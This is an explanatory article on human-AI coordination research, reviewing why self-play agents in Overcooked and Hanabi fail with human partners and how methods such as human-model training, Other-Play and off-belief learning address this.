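# Why AI assistants fail when people behave differently than expected

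## What does it mean for an agent to assume how its human partner will act?

Overcooked is a cooperative video game in which players cook together in a shared kitchen, and researchers use a simplified version to test whether AI agents can work with people. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that when human players left plates on several counters, the trained agents stopped making progress. They either stood still in a corner or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again, even though they were still capable of every step needed to make another soup.

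Human-AI coordination is the problem of building an agent that does well at a shared task alongside a person it has never met. Any such agent makes an assumption about the person, in the sense that its behaviour scores well if the partner acts in certain ways and may score poorly otherwise. A programmer may have written the assumption down as a rule, or a model may have learned it from recordings of people. Often nobody stated it, and it comes from the partners the agent practised with. The kitchen agents, for example, had most likely practised with partners that seldom left plates lying around. Whatever an agent assumes about people, openly or through its training, is called its human model. If no setting of that model matches the real person, the model is misspecified.

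### Policies, partners and returns

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent has a policy, and for the purposes of analysis so does its partner, even if the partner is a person who doesn't think of their behavior as following a rule. Most tasks in this literature are common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward, so no player can gain by making a partner worse off.

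The return, written J(agent, partner), is the total reward that a pair of policies can expect when they play together (researchers usually give later rewards slightly less weight). An agent's return is therefore defined only with a particular partner. The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the highest return with it. Nobody can compute exact best responses in large games, so researchers approximate them by training.

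Training needs partners, and the cheapest partner is the agent itself. In self-play, the agent trains with copies of itself, and the learning algorithm looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint return. A designer can also train the agent with a partner population, a set of simulated partners that may differ from one another. In either case the algorithm solves the same kind of problem:

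- In training, it chooses the agent that maximises the average of J(agent, partner) over partners drawn from a distribution P-train.
- In use, the agent earns the average of J(agent, partner) over partners drawn from a different distribution, P-people.

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this kind of research, defines the target in nearly these terms, as the average return with a set of partners not used in training. The training objective doesn't include human partners unless a designer adds them. Suppose agent A scores slightly higher than agent B with the training partners, but B does far better with every human. Training will select A, which is the correct result under that objective.

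Tests with people are slow and expensive. One cheaper check is cross-play, in which researchers train several agents separately and then pair them with each other. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) argued in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that if agents from separate runs of one training method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with partners produced another way, let alone with humans. A good cross-play score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because agents trained by the same method may share habits that no person has.

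The other check uses a model as a stand-in for the person. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked and divided the recordings in two. They trained a separate model on each half using behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning that teaches a model to copy recorded human actions. The model receives a description of the kitchen and outputs a probability for each possible action, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. One model served as the agent's training partner. The other, which the agent had not trained with, was the human proxy, meaning it played the human's part in tests.

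Models cloned from recorded human play do badly in situations that the recordings lack. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) addressed this for the card game Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They first cloned human play, using 101,096 games in the two-player case, then refined the clones by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward), with a penalty for drifting from the cloned behaviour. Even a good proxy misses some human behaviour. Carroll and colleagues noticed that real people learn an agent's habits during a game and work around them, which their own proxy could not do.

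### Why the same error is harmless in chess and costly in a kitchen

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker that needed little information about people. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees, in which the agent moves first and the human second, to explain why working with a human partner is different.

The first tree is a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one side wins the other loses. The agent assumes the human will play perfectly, works out the human's best answer to each move, and goes right, where it can count on a reward of 3. The human then picks the worse branch, so the agent's assumption turns out to be false, but it gets 7 instead of 3.

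This holds generally for two-player zero-sum games. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and an agent that plays its half of one is guaranteed a minimum expected reward, whatever its opponent does. Such games may have several equilibria, but Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that these are interchangeable, so it does not matter if the two players have prepared different ones. If the agent is wrong about its opponent, it may miss a chance to exploit a weakness, but its expected reward does not fall below the minimum. All this depends on self-play having reached an equilibrium, which in a large game is a matter of degree.

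In the second tree, both players want a high reward. The agent goes left because that leads to the best outcome, 8, if the human then makes the right move. The human makes the wrong move, and both get 1, the worst result on the tree. The agent's plan had no protection against this because it depended entirely on the human's next move.

A made-up example with one extra option shows how large the error has to be before it matters. Let "left" pay 8 if the partner makes the matching move and 1 if not, and let "right" pay 5 whatever the partner does. If the partner matches with probability p, then left is worth

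8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p,

and this exceeds 5 only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. An agent that assumes a perfect partner sets p to 1 and always goes left. With a partner who matches three times in ten it earns 3.1 on average and gives up 1.9 compared with going right. With a partner who matches six times in ten the assumption is still badly wrong, yet it costs nothing, because left is worth 5.2 and remains the better choice. So an inaccurate human model does damage where it changes what the agent does, and a measure of how well the model predicts people will not by itself reveal how much reward the agent is losing.

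Planning for the worst case, which works in chess, doesn't solve the agent's problem either. A cautious agent here always chooses right over left, which guarantees a payoff of 5. With a partner who matches nine times in ten, choosing left would earn 7.3 on average. Protecting the agent against every possible partner therefore lowers its payoff with good partners.

An agent can learn to assume that p equals 1 without anyone programming it to. When two copies of a policy train together, both improve and the partner copy learns to match, so by the end of training left has earned a reward of 8 every time. The agent's experience is accurate, but it comes from playing with a copy of itself rather than a person. Carroll and colleagues tested whether this mismatch occurs with real people in Overcooked and found that it does, to a degree that varied with the kitchen.

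Coordination can also fail when neither partner makes a mistake. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that meet head-on and can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Self-play settles on one side at random. Each robot does fine with its own training partner, but when the designers pair robots from independent training runs, half of the encounters end in a crash. Swerving right is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners follow it. Different equilibria in a common-payoff game are not interchangeable, and the agent has no guarantee like the one that protects the chess program.

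### The two test games

Most of the experiments on this question use one of two games. Carroll and colleagues built the research version of Overcooked because they wanted a task that made coordination hard but was easy for learning algorithms to handle. Two cooks move on a small grid, and both players can see the entire kitchen. At each timestep, each cook can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact", which has an effect that depends on what the cook is facing. To make a soup, the pair must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Both players then receive 20 points and start again. Test games lasted 400 timesteps. The released software, HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, allows up to three ingredients per soup.

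The original study used five kitchens, and they are still the usual test set.

| Layout | The kitchen | What the players must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space | How to move without bumping into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for a different job | Who should fill pots and who should deliver |
| Coordination Ring | A ring-shaped route between two opposite corners | How to get round without blocking the partner |
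| Forced Coordination | Neither player can serve a soup alone | A joint plan for handing things over |
| Counter Circuit | A long way round, with a counter between onions and pots | That passing onions across the counter beats carrying them |

A situation in the Asymmetric Advantages layout shows how an agent's model of its human partner affects what it does. One soup is ready to serve, and a second pot still needs onions. The human is standing near the dishes and the cooked soup, but the layout lets the human fill pots faster and the agent deliver faster. The best plan is therefore for the human to turn round and fetch an onion while the agent serves. However, the human may well just pick up a nearby dish. If the agent's policy suits only an optimal partner, the agent still goes to get its own dish, and both cooks end up trying to deliver the same soup while the other pot sits unfilled.

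Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who share one score. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each can see everyone's hand except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard a card, or use one of the team's eight information tokens to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. The team regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit. The maximum score is 25, and a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

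Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify all 25 useful cards by colour and number through literal information alone. Players therefore also have to infer why a teammate chose a particular hint. Someone who learns only that one of their cards is red can reason that their teammate probably wouldn't have used a hint token on it unless it were playable, and can play it without knowing its number. Bard and colleagues note that even beginners do this in their first game.

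Such reasoning leaves much room for private codes. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned in training to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. This works well between two such agents, but a human partner has no way to guess it. People have codes too. Dizdarević and colleagues collected games from an online community whose members follow many shared conventions and mix them as they play. The researchers report that one method averaged 24.61 out of 25 with its own training partners, but they consider playing with unfamiliar partners, especially people, an unsolved problem.

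### Ad hoc teamwork

Two research programmes study how to work with strangers, and they differ mainly in who they assume the stranger is. The older one is ad hoc teamwork, the problem of working with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which extends the idea to language models, credits Bowling and McCracken with introducing it in 2005. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues established it as a defined field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), where they challenged other researchers to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". They open with an example in which a cyclist falls badly in a park, and several bystanders who share no language have to work out who will call an ambulance and who knows first aid. They also describe pick-up soccer, where a good player judges the others' ability within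 minutes, then takes the middle of the field among weaker players or a supporting role among stronger ones.

Stone and colleagues also specified a test for comparing agents. It uses a pool of competent teammates, meaning that each belongs to at least one team from the pool that reaches a minimum expected score on every task. The tester draws a team that meets this standard, replaces a random member with the candidate agent, and records the score. After many repetitions with different teams and tasks, the agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate. The agent may know what the pool is like, but not who has been drawn from it. In the terms used above, the goal is a best response to a distribution of partners, which is how Treutlein and colleagues describe this research programme.

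*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces ad hoc teamwork to three assumptions. The teammates have had no chance to agree on roles or signals beforehand. The agent may influence what its teammates do, but cannot change how they decide or learn. Everyone is collaborative, so any individual aims do not conflict with the shared one. Individual papers have often assumed more. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2022) criticizes earlier work for assuming that agents could see their teammates' actions, received a reward signal while they worked, or already knew the task, when a robot in a real workplace may have none of this information.

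The survey also describes the standard method, in which the designer gives the agent a list of "types", each a complete policy that a teammate might follow. During play, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type based on how well it predicted the teammate's latest action, then acts on the result. The types may come from an expert's rules, from data or from simulated training; one group used programs that a large class of students had written for an assignment. The method assumes that the new teammate is one of the types on the list. If a person is none of them, the model is misspecified, but the probabilities still add up to one, and the agent can become confident in whichever wrong type best predicts the person's actions.

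### Zero-shot coordination

In 2020, Hu and colleagues considered a different problem, in which several firms build self-driving cars that will have to deal with one another in traffic situations nobody has foreseen. The firms cannot agree in advance on what each car will do, but they can agree on a training method, and they must decide which one to use. Working well with a new partner from the first encounter, without further training, is called zero-shot coordination.

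This problem assumes that the partner has prepared for it. Hu and colleagues state that their agents need to coordinate only with others optimised for the same setting, not with arbitrary teams. Treutlein and colleagues intend the independent training of agents to represent people thinking a problem through separately, and the shared training method to represent a common general approach to such problems.

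The right action depends on which assumption the agent makes. If one of the swerving robots joins a road where most others already swerve right, it should, as an ad hoc teammate, swerve right too. Designers who have no existing traffic to fit in with and no way to choose a side would do better to have all their robots slow down, which requires no agreement about sides, even if it takes longer.

Researchers disagree about how zero-shot coordination relates to ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues class it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards, while Ribeiro and colleagues place it outside the field. For someone designing an assistant, the label matters less than whether a human fits either approach's description of a partner.

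People resemble ad hoc teammates in that they arrive without prior coordination and the designer cannot reprogram them. But researchers construct the pool of competent teammates, and no one has a list of the policies that people follow. A novice cook may not meet the competence standard. People also change their behavior as they play, partly in response to the agent, and Stone and colleagues conceded that even the simplest version of their problem becomes complicated once the teammate adapts.

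Unlike a fixed list of types, zero-shot coordination allows for a human partner who is also trying to work out what the other side will do. But the person has not run the agent's training method, and knows things that the formal problem deliberately removes. Hu and colleagues mention the puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York City and must each decide where to wait. People can solve it because certain places stand out to anyone who knows the city. In zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues define it, the options have no names or associations, so an agent built for it cannot use the cues that a human partner would use first.

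Dizdarević and colleagues treat work with humans as ad hoc teamwork in which the pool of possible partners consists of human strategies. This definition is reasonable, but the whole difficulty then lies in describing the pool. Hu and colleagues had already observed that if designers could accurately predict how people will act in any situation, they would only need to train a best response to the prediction. When they wrote, most research on predicting human choices dealt with single decisions and very small games.

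## What happens when an agent trained with copies of itself is paired with a person?

Carroll and colleagues had tried a rough version of this approach in Overcooked the year before. They trained an agent to play well with a model cloned from human play, and compared it with agents trained without human data. They tested the agents first with a human proxy and then with 60 people.

### The recordings and the human models

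The recorded players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each game lasted about 1,200 timesteps. The researchers discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one player could have scored alone. This left about 16 games for most kitchens and 12 for Forced Coordination.

Because there was so little to learn from, the researchers gave the cloned models a simplified description of the kitchen. It consisted of 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion and whether the player is next to an empty counter. The models still got stuck at times, for instance when two of them kept walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a model take a random action after three timesteps in the same place.

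The researchers trained five versions of the training model and five of the human proxy. They chose one of each by hand, looking for a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training model, because a clone usually plays a little worse than the people it copies. When they paired the models with copies of themselves, most scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but clearly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

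Later work gives reasons to be careful with these models. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the share of deliveries and onion-loading each player did in recorded human games and in games played by the cloned models, using three of the kitchens. The models covered only part of the human range. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) suggests that the game may have run too fast for people to react during recording. If so, the models learned some hesitation that came from the interface.

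### Six agents and what each prepared for

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Partner it prepared for |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | Reinforcement learning | A copy of itself |
| Population-trained agent | Reinforcement learning in a group of three | The other agents in the group |
| Joint planner | Search for the best plan for both cooks | A cook who follows the same near-optimal plan |
| Imitation agent | Copies recorded human actions | None in particular |
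| Human-aware agent | Reinforcement learning | The cloned training model |
| Human-aware planner | Search for the best reply to a predicted partner | The cloned training model |

The second agent came from population-based training, which trains several agents with one another. It regularly replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best and slightly changes the copy's training settings. Carroll and colleagues included this method because an agent that has played with several partners might cope better with a new one.

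In most kitchens, a human-aware agent that trained with a competent human model from the start tended to let the model earn all the reward and never learned to cook properly. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy with the human model. They skipped this step in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone.

### Results with the human proxy

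The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with partners like themselves, but did far worse with the human proxy and struggled even to match the imitation agent. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, later tested the same two methods with cloned human proxies across the five kitchens. Self-play averaged 65.8 and population-based training 66.8, or a little over three soups per game.

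A drop like this does not by itself show that the agent is at fault, because the proxy cooks more slowly than a copy of the agent, and any team that includes it will probably deliver fewer soups. To separate the two causes, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the proxy used in the test. They called its score the "gold standard" because this agent had access to its test partner during training.

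Let S be the self-play agent, H the proxy and G the gold-standard agent. The drop then splits into two parts:

J(S, S) − J(S, H) = [J(S, S) − J(G, H)] + [J(G, H) − J(S, H)].

The first bracket is the reward the team loses because H is a weaker cook than S. The second is the reward it loses because S prepared for the wrong partner. This second loss was substantial, but the human-aware agent recovered a good part of it. The rest came from differences between the model that agent trained with and the proxy. The imitation agent mostly scored between the self-play agents and the human-aware agent, so copying human play was less useful than learning how to respond to it.

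G is a product of training and only approximates a best response, and S is not always the best that two players can do. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, a team of agent and proxy scored higher than a team of two agents. Carroll and colleagues took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had trouble finding the role the human model played.

### The planner that got stuck

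The joint planner is a useful comparison because it learns nothing from experience with partners. It uses the rules of the game to search for the best sequence of actions for both cooks, up to three deliveries ahead. It takes only the first step of its own part, sees what the partner did, then plans again for both cooks. The search was so slow that the researchers could run it in only two kitchens, for 100 timesteps per game. They multiplied the resulting scores by four.

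This planner scored higher than the self-play agent when each was paired with a copy of itself. When the planner was paired with the proxy, its score fell far below the gold standard. Much of the drop seemed to occur because its plans relied on a partner who wastes no steps, while people play much more slowly.

Next, Carroll and colleagues gave a planner a model of its partner, the proxy. The planner did well when that model was the proxy itself. When it was instead the training model, which they had cloned by the same method from the other half of the same recordings, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

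To keep the search manageable, the researchers made every player deterministic, so a cloned model always took its most probable action. This can turn a small difference between two models into complete disagreement. Suppose that in some situation the training model gives "step aside" a probability of 51% and "walk forward" 49%, while the proxy has these probabilities reversed. The two models are nearly identical as descriptions of a person, but when each must take its most probable action, the training model always steps aside and the proxy always walks forward.

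Suppose the planner meets the proxy in a narrow passage. The planner predicts that the proxy will step aside, so it walks forward. The proxy also walks forward, they collide, and neither moves. The planner observes the kitchen again, but nothing has changed, so it makes the same prediction and walks forward again. Replanning updates the planner's information about where everyone is standing, but not its model of the partner.

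The loops exaggerate what would happen outside a simulation, because a real person would not keep walking into someone for the rest of the game. Still, they are the study's clearest case of an agent failing because of an error in its human model. The planner had a perfect model of the rules and could plan from any position, and only its model of the partner differed between success and failure. The human-aware agent coped with the same training model, probably because it had trained with a version that picked actions according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one.

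### Results with people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 workers aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk. The study was between-subjects, meaning each person played with only one of the three agents: the self-play agent, the population-trained agent or the human-aware agent. Everyone played all five kitchens in the same order.

When paired with people, the human-aware agent earned more than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than expected from the variation within them, found an overall effect of agent type, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01. In pairwise comparisons, the human-aware agent beat the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some kitchens, a person working with the human-aware agent also did significantly better than two people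 working together.

The statistical evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. A reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues pointed out that the error bars overlapped in all but two kitchens. The analysis also appears to treat each game as an independent observation, although each person played several games and games by the same person tend to be similar.

The researchers also removed 41 games before the analysis. Some were broken or incomplete. In many others, the participants made no real attempt to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. With the uncooperative games put back, the overall effect shrank to F(2,250) = 4.10, and the advantage over self-play narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .06). The paper reports p < .01 for this overall effect, but that F value gives a p of about .018. Leaving out uncooperative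 participants makes sense if the question is how well agents help people who want help, but some of the people who use an assistant will also test its limits.

All three groups went through the kitchens in the same order, so the order matters less for comparing agents. It makes the kitchens harder to compare with each other, because people had more practice by the time they reached the later ones.

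The effect was weaker with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt to the agent, which their proxy could not do. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play and population-trained agents always carried a finished soup along the same path, even when a person was standing in it. People noticed this and kept the path clear. This adaptation helps a rigid agent's score more than that of an agent that already fits in with its partner.

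The simulation also favoured the human-aware agent because the model it had trained with was probably closer to the proxy than to any real person. The model and the proxy were built with the same method and drew on the same pool of players. A smaller complication is that the researchers improved the training settings after the study with people and updated only the simulation results, so the agents in those results were not identical to the ones that played with people.

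Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each policy predicted the participants' actions. They used cross-entropy, which penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the person took. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted poorly and often put almost all their probability on the wrong action, so the researchers had to set a minimum probability of 0.1% to keep the penalties within bounds. The cloned models predicted people much better. This supports the idea that self-play and population training had prepared agents for partners unlike people, although better prediction does not necessarily bring a higher reward.

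The quality of the human model may also explain why the results differed between kitchens. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the cloned model was very poor, so the human-aware agent had also prepared for the wrong partner. Carroll and colleagues thought its remaining errors held it back in these kitchens. In one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, the problem was the training itself, which produced an agent that left most of the hard work to its partner.

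### What the failures looked like

Carroll and colleagues describe their account of the agents' behaviour as speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, but people used both. When the person moved on to filling the bottom pot, the agent would stand waiting for them to deal with the soup in the top one. The human-aware agent learned to use either pot, depending on the situation.

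In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually went round in one fixed direction for each part of the task, while people had no preferred direction. When an agent and a person met head-on, the agent kept pushing forward, and they kept colliding until the person gave way. The human-aware agent tended to adapt to the person's route when bringing onions to the pots, but when carrying a plate to collect a soup, it kept to the shorter route even if the person was in the way.

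Each of these habits works well with a copy of the agent. Two agents that only use the top pot never leave each other waiting at it, and two agents that always go clockwise don't meet head-on. Self-play therefore did not penalize these habits during training.

### Did the human model help because it was human?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their human-aware agent may have succeeded for a different reason. A cloned model acts more randomly than a well-trained agent. An agent that trains with it will find onions in odd places and its partner in the way, and may simply learn to handle more situations. If so, any sufficiently erratic partner would have worked as well, and the human recordings were unnecessary.

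The researchers thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training, which should produce agents that cope with more situations, failed in much the same way as self-play. This is weak evidence, because the population consisted of three agents that had the same network design and had trained with one another. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) say in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that both this kind of training and self-play produce agents too closely fitted to their training partners.

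The planner is better evidence because it can work out a plan from any arrangement of the kitchen, so no situation is unfamiliar to it in the way it might be to a trained network. It still did badly with the proxy and improved when given the exact human model. Unfamiliar situations therefore can't fully explain the failure, at least for this planner in two kitchens. The result doesn't show how much of the trained agents' failure came from lacking an accurate human model. It also doesn't show that an imperfect human model is useful, since the planner that used one got stuck.

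Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost reward. Gessler and colleagues later found that more varied starting positions closed much of the gap between separately trained agents in these kitchens, but they tested this with AI partners, not people.

In a follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) trained agents with human models in four new kitchens and started some of the training games from situations that had come up in human play. Those agents passed more hand-written tests, which checked, for example, whether an agent would take over when its partner stopped moving. But their average reward with a separate set of human models stayed the same or fell, so an agent can evidently handle more situations without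 scoring higher with a typical partner. Because all of these agents trained with human models, the experiment doesn't show how the extra situations would have affected agents trained with copies of themselves.

A direct test would replace the cloned model with a partner that is equally erratic but not modelled on people. Yan and colleagues' method comes close. Their training partner takes a random action with a fixed probability, one half in most kitchens, and otherwise acts as a copy of the agent. Agents trained this way, without human data, averaged 114.1 with the cloned human proxies, compared with 65.8 for plain self-play. Much of the lost reward can therefore be recovered without a model of people.

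It is less clear how much of that is due to randomness, because the method also trains the agent to predict its partner's next action from the last five steps. Yan and colleagues tested the random partner without the prediction part by pairing the trained agent with other AI agents, and it beat self-play in four of the five kitchens. The exception was Forced Coordination, where a partner who acts at random too often makes it hard to deliver any soup. In Coordination Ring, they also varied the amount of randomness in the full method. Reward with the human proxy was highest when half of the training partner's actions were random and fell beyond that.

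## Does the failure come from clashing conventions or from unfamiliar situations?

Training with a partner that acts at random half the time may help because the agent practices in more situations. It may also help because such a partner can't stick to private conventions, so the agent gains little by learning them. These explanations call for different remedies. An agent whose habits clash with a person's has to discover the person's habits or find a way to do without them, and practice in unusual kitchens won't teach it to do either. Practice may be enough for an agent that has never seen a plate on a certain counter.

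Gessler and colleagues distinguish three causes of the gap between self-play and cross-play, which is the drop in return when agents swap their training partners for agents from other runs. The first is poor training, where a run is unstable or gets stuck on a mediocre policy. The second is brittleness, where an agent plays well in familiar situations but breaks down when a stranger's route or timing creates a new one. The third is incompatible conventions, which they regard as the only true coordination problem. A cross-play score doesn't show which cause is responsible, because all three lead to pairs that deliver few soups. Researchers have therefore built small games that isolate one cause at a time.

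### The lever game

Hu and colleagues isolate the convention problem in a game that has ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating. Both get a reward of 1 if they pull the same lever and nothing if they don't. The levers have no shared names or positions, so each player can only pick at random. They match one time in ten, so the expected reward is 0.1.

Now suppose that one lever gives a reward of only 0.9. A pair that trains together will not settle on it, because the other nine levers each give 1. But two strangers who both try for 1 have to guess among those nine, so they earn 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. If they both choose the 0.9 lever, they earn 0.9 every time, and they can do this without any agreement because it is the only lever with a different reward. In 30 training runs, self-play agents earned the full reward of 1 with their training partners but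 failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

The 0.9 lever is the right choice only with a partner who reasons the same way. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an ad hoc teammate whose partners all come from self-play should guess among the nine better levers. None of those partners ever pulls the 0.9 lever, so pulling it would earn nothing.

### Symmetries and Other-Play

Hu and colleagues generalise the lever game using symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. If φ is a symmetry, action φ(a) leads from state φ(s) to φ(s′) with the same probability as action a leads from s to s′, and the rewards and observations correspond too. For example, if a robot has to reach the centre of a square room, flipping the room from left to right changes nothing as long as the actions "left" and "right" also swap. In the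 lever game, the symmetries are all the ways of shuffling the nine levers with a reward of 1. None of them moves the 0.9 lever, because that would change the rewards.

A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If π always pulls lever 3 and φ turns lever 3 into lever 7, then φ(π) always pulls lever 7. Nothing in the game's description favours one policy over the other, so a self-play run may end with either.

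Self-play looks for the policy with the highest J(π₁, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the parts that the two players follow. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, looks instead for the policy with the highest value of

average over all symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

In Other-Play, each player must do well with a partner that has the same policy but may have broken the symmetries differently. "Both pull lever 3" scores 1 in self-play but averages 1/9 in Other-Play, because a random shuffle leaves lever 3 in place one time in nine. "Both pull the 0.9 lever" scores 0.9 in both.

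The designer only has to change what the agents observe during training. At the start of each practice game, the program randomly relabels the game separately for each player, who then sees and acts in that version. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours as the symmetries. A card that looks red to one agent may look blue to the other, so a rule such as "a red hint means play your newest card" fails most of the time in training, and the learning algorithm does not reinforce it.

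Hu and colleagues also argue that designers who cannot share labels should all choose Other-Play. Without shared labels, a learning rule can't favour a policy over its relabelled versions, so in effect it produces all the versions equally often. When two players draw their versions at random like this, their expected return equals the policy's Other-Play value, because only the difference between the two relabellings matters. Other-Play finds the policy with the highest value. If one designer uses Other-Play, another therefore can't do better with a different rule, which makes Other-Play an equilibrium among learning rules.

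### Other-Play with AI partners and with people

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play in Hanabi by adding it to an existing self-play method. They trained 12 agents with each version, using four network designs and three runs of each. Agents from plain self-play averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own partners and 2.52 in cross-play. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. However, an extra training task, predicting whether a card is playable, raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without using symmetries. Hu and colleagues think this task encourages agents to act on the literal information in hints. Agents trained with both additions scored 22.07 in cross-play.

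Some private codes survived. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and rearranging the colours can't disrupt this rule because it treats every colour alike.

The researchers then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers used each deck twice, with a different person and a different agent each time.

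People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Teams kept their points when this happened, although the usual rules would give them zero. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three (p = .004). Hu and colleagues call the results preliminary. The self-play agent came from earlier published work, so the two agents may have differed in more than the use of Other-Play. With one game per person, the results also show little about how people adjust to an agent over time.

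The self-play agent was also better at cross-play than most self-play agents. It averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, yet it still did badly with people. Evidently, agents from separate runs can coordinate with one another even when people find them hard to understand.

### Off-belief learning

Other-Play removes codes that depend on arbitrary labels, but the "any colour" code doesn't depend on them. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) went further by controlling what an agent may infer from its partner's actions. A hint's literal content, such as a card's colour, is grounded information because the rules guarantee it. Concluding that the card is playable requires an assumption about how the partner chooses hints.

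An off-belief agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen them. It plans for the future on the assumption that both players will follow the new policy, π₁. If π₀ picks actions at random, a hint reveals nothing about the partner's intentions, and only the grounded information remains. Training for Hanabi works as follows:

1. Let π₀ play many games and train a belief model on them. The model predicts the cards in a player's own hand from what that player has seen.
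2. While training π₁, draw a possible hand from the belief model on each turn and construct an imaginary game in which the player holds those cards.
3. Try an action in the imaginary game, let the partner reply using the current π₁, and use the result to update the estimated value of the action.
4. When π₁ has settled, either stop or use it as the new π₀ and repeat the process. Each repetition adds a level.

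The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act on a card's colour or number later.

In self-play, the best way to interpret a hint depends on how the partner gives hints, and the best way to give hints depends on how the partner interprets them, so many codes are stable. In off-belief learning, π₀ fixes the interpretation of the past before training begins, so each possible action on the last turn has a definite value. Once the last turn is settled, so are the values of actions on the turn before it, and so on back to the start of the game. Hu and colleagues use this to prove that a given π₀ has only one solution, although in practice separate runs can diverge at higher levels.

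A simple game illustrates off-belief learning. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to name it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Self-play pairs use the light, but "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others, so pairs from different runs score either 10 or −10. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and earn 5 with partners from any run. An agent trained to do well with a random partner ends the game for 1 point, since removing the barrier would lose 5 points and its partner would still guess at random. Off-belief learning avoids this mistake because it treats only past actions as random.

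In two-player Hanabi, Hu and colleagues also paired their agents with a model cloned from the games of people on an online platform.

| Agent | With its own partner | In cross-play | With the clone of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 agent uses no conventions and still scores nearly 21. It does slightly worse than Other-Play in cross-play but five points better with the clone, so choosing between them by cross-play score would have picked the wrong agent for a human-like partner. Other-Play agents in Hanabi consistently develop the same codes based on card numbers, but the human players evidently don't use these codes.

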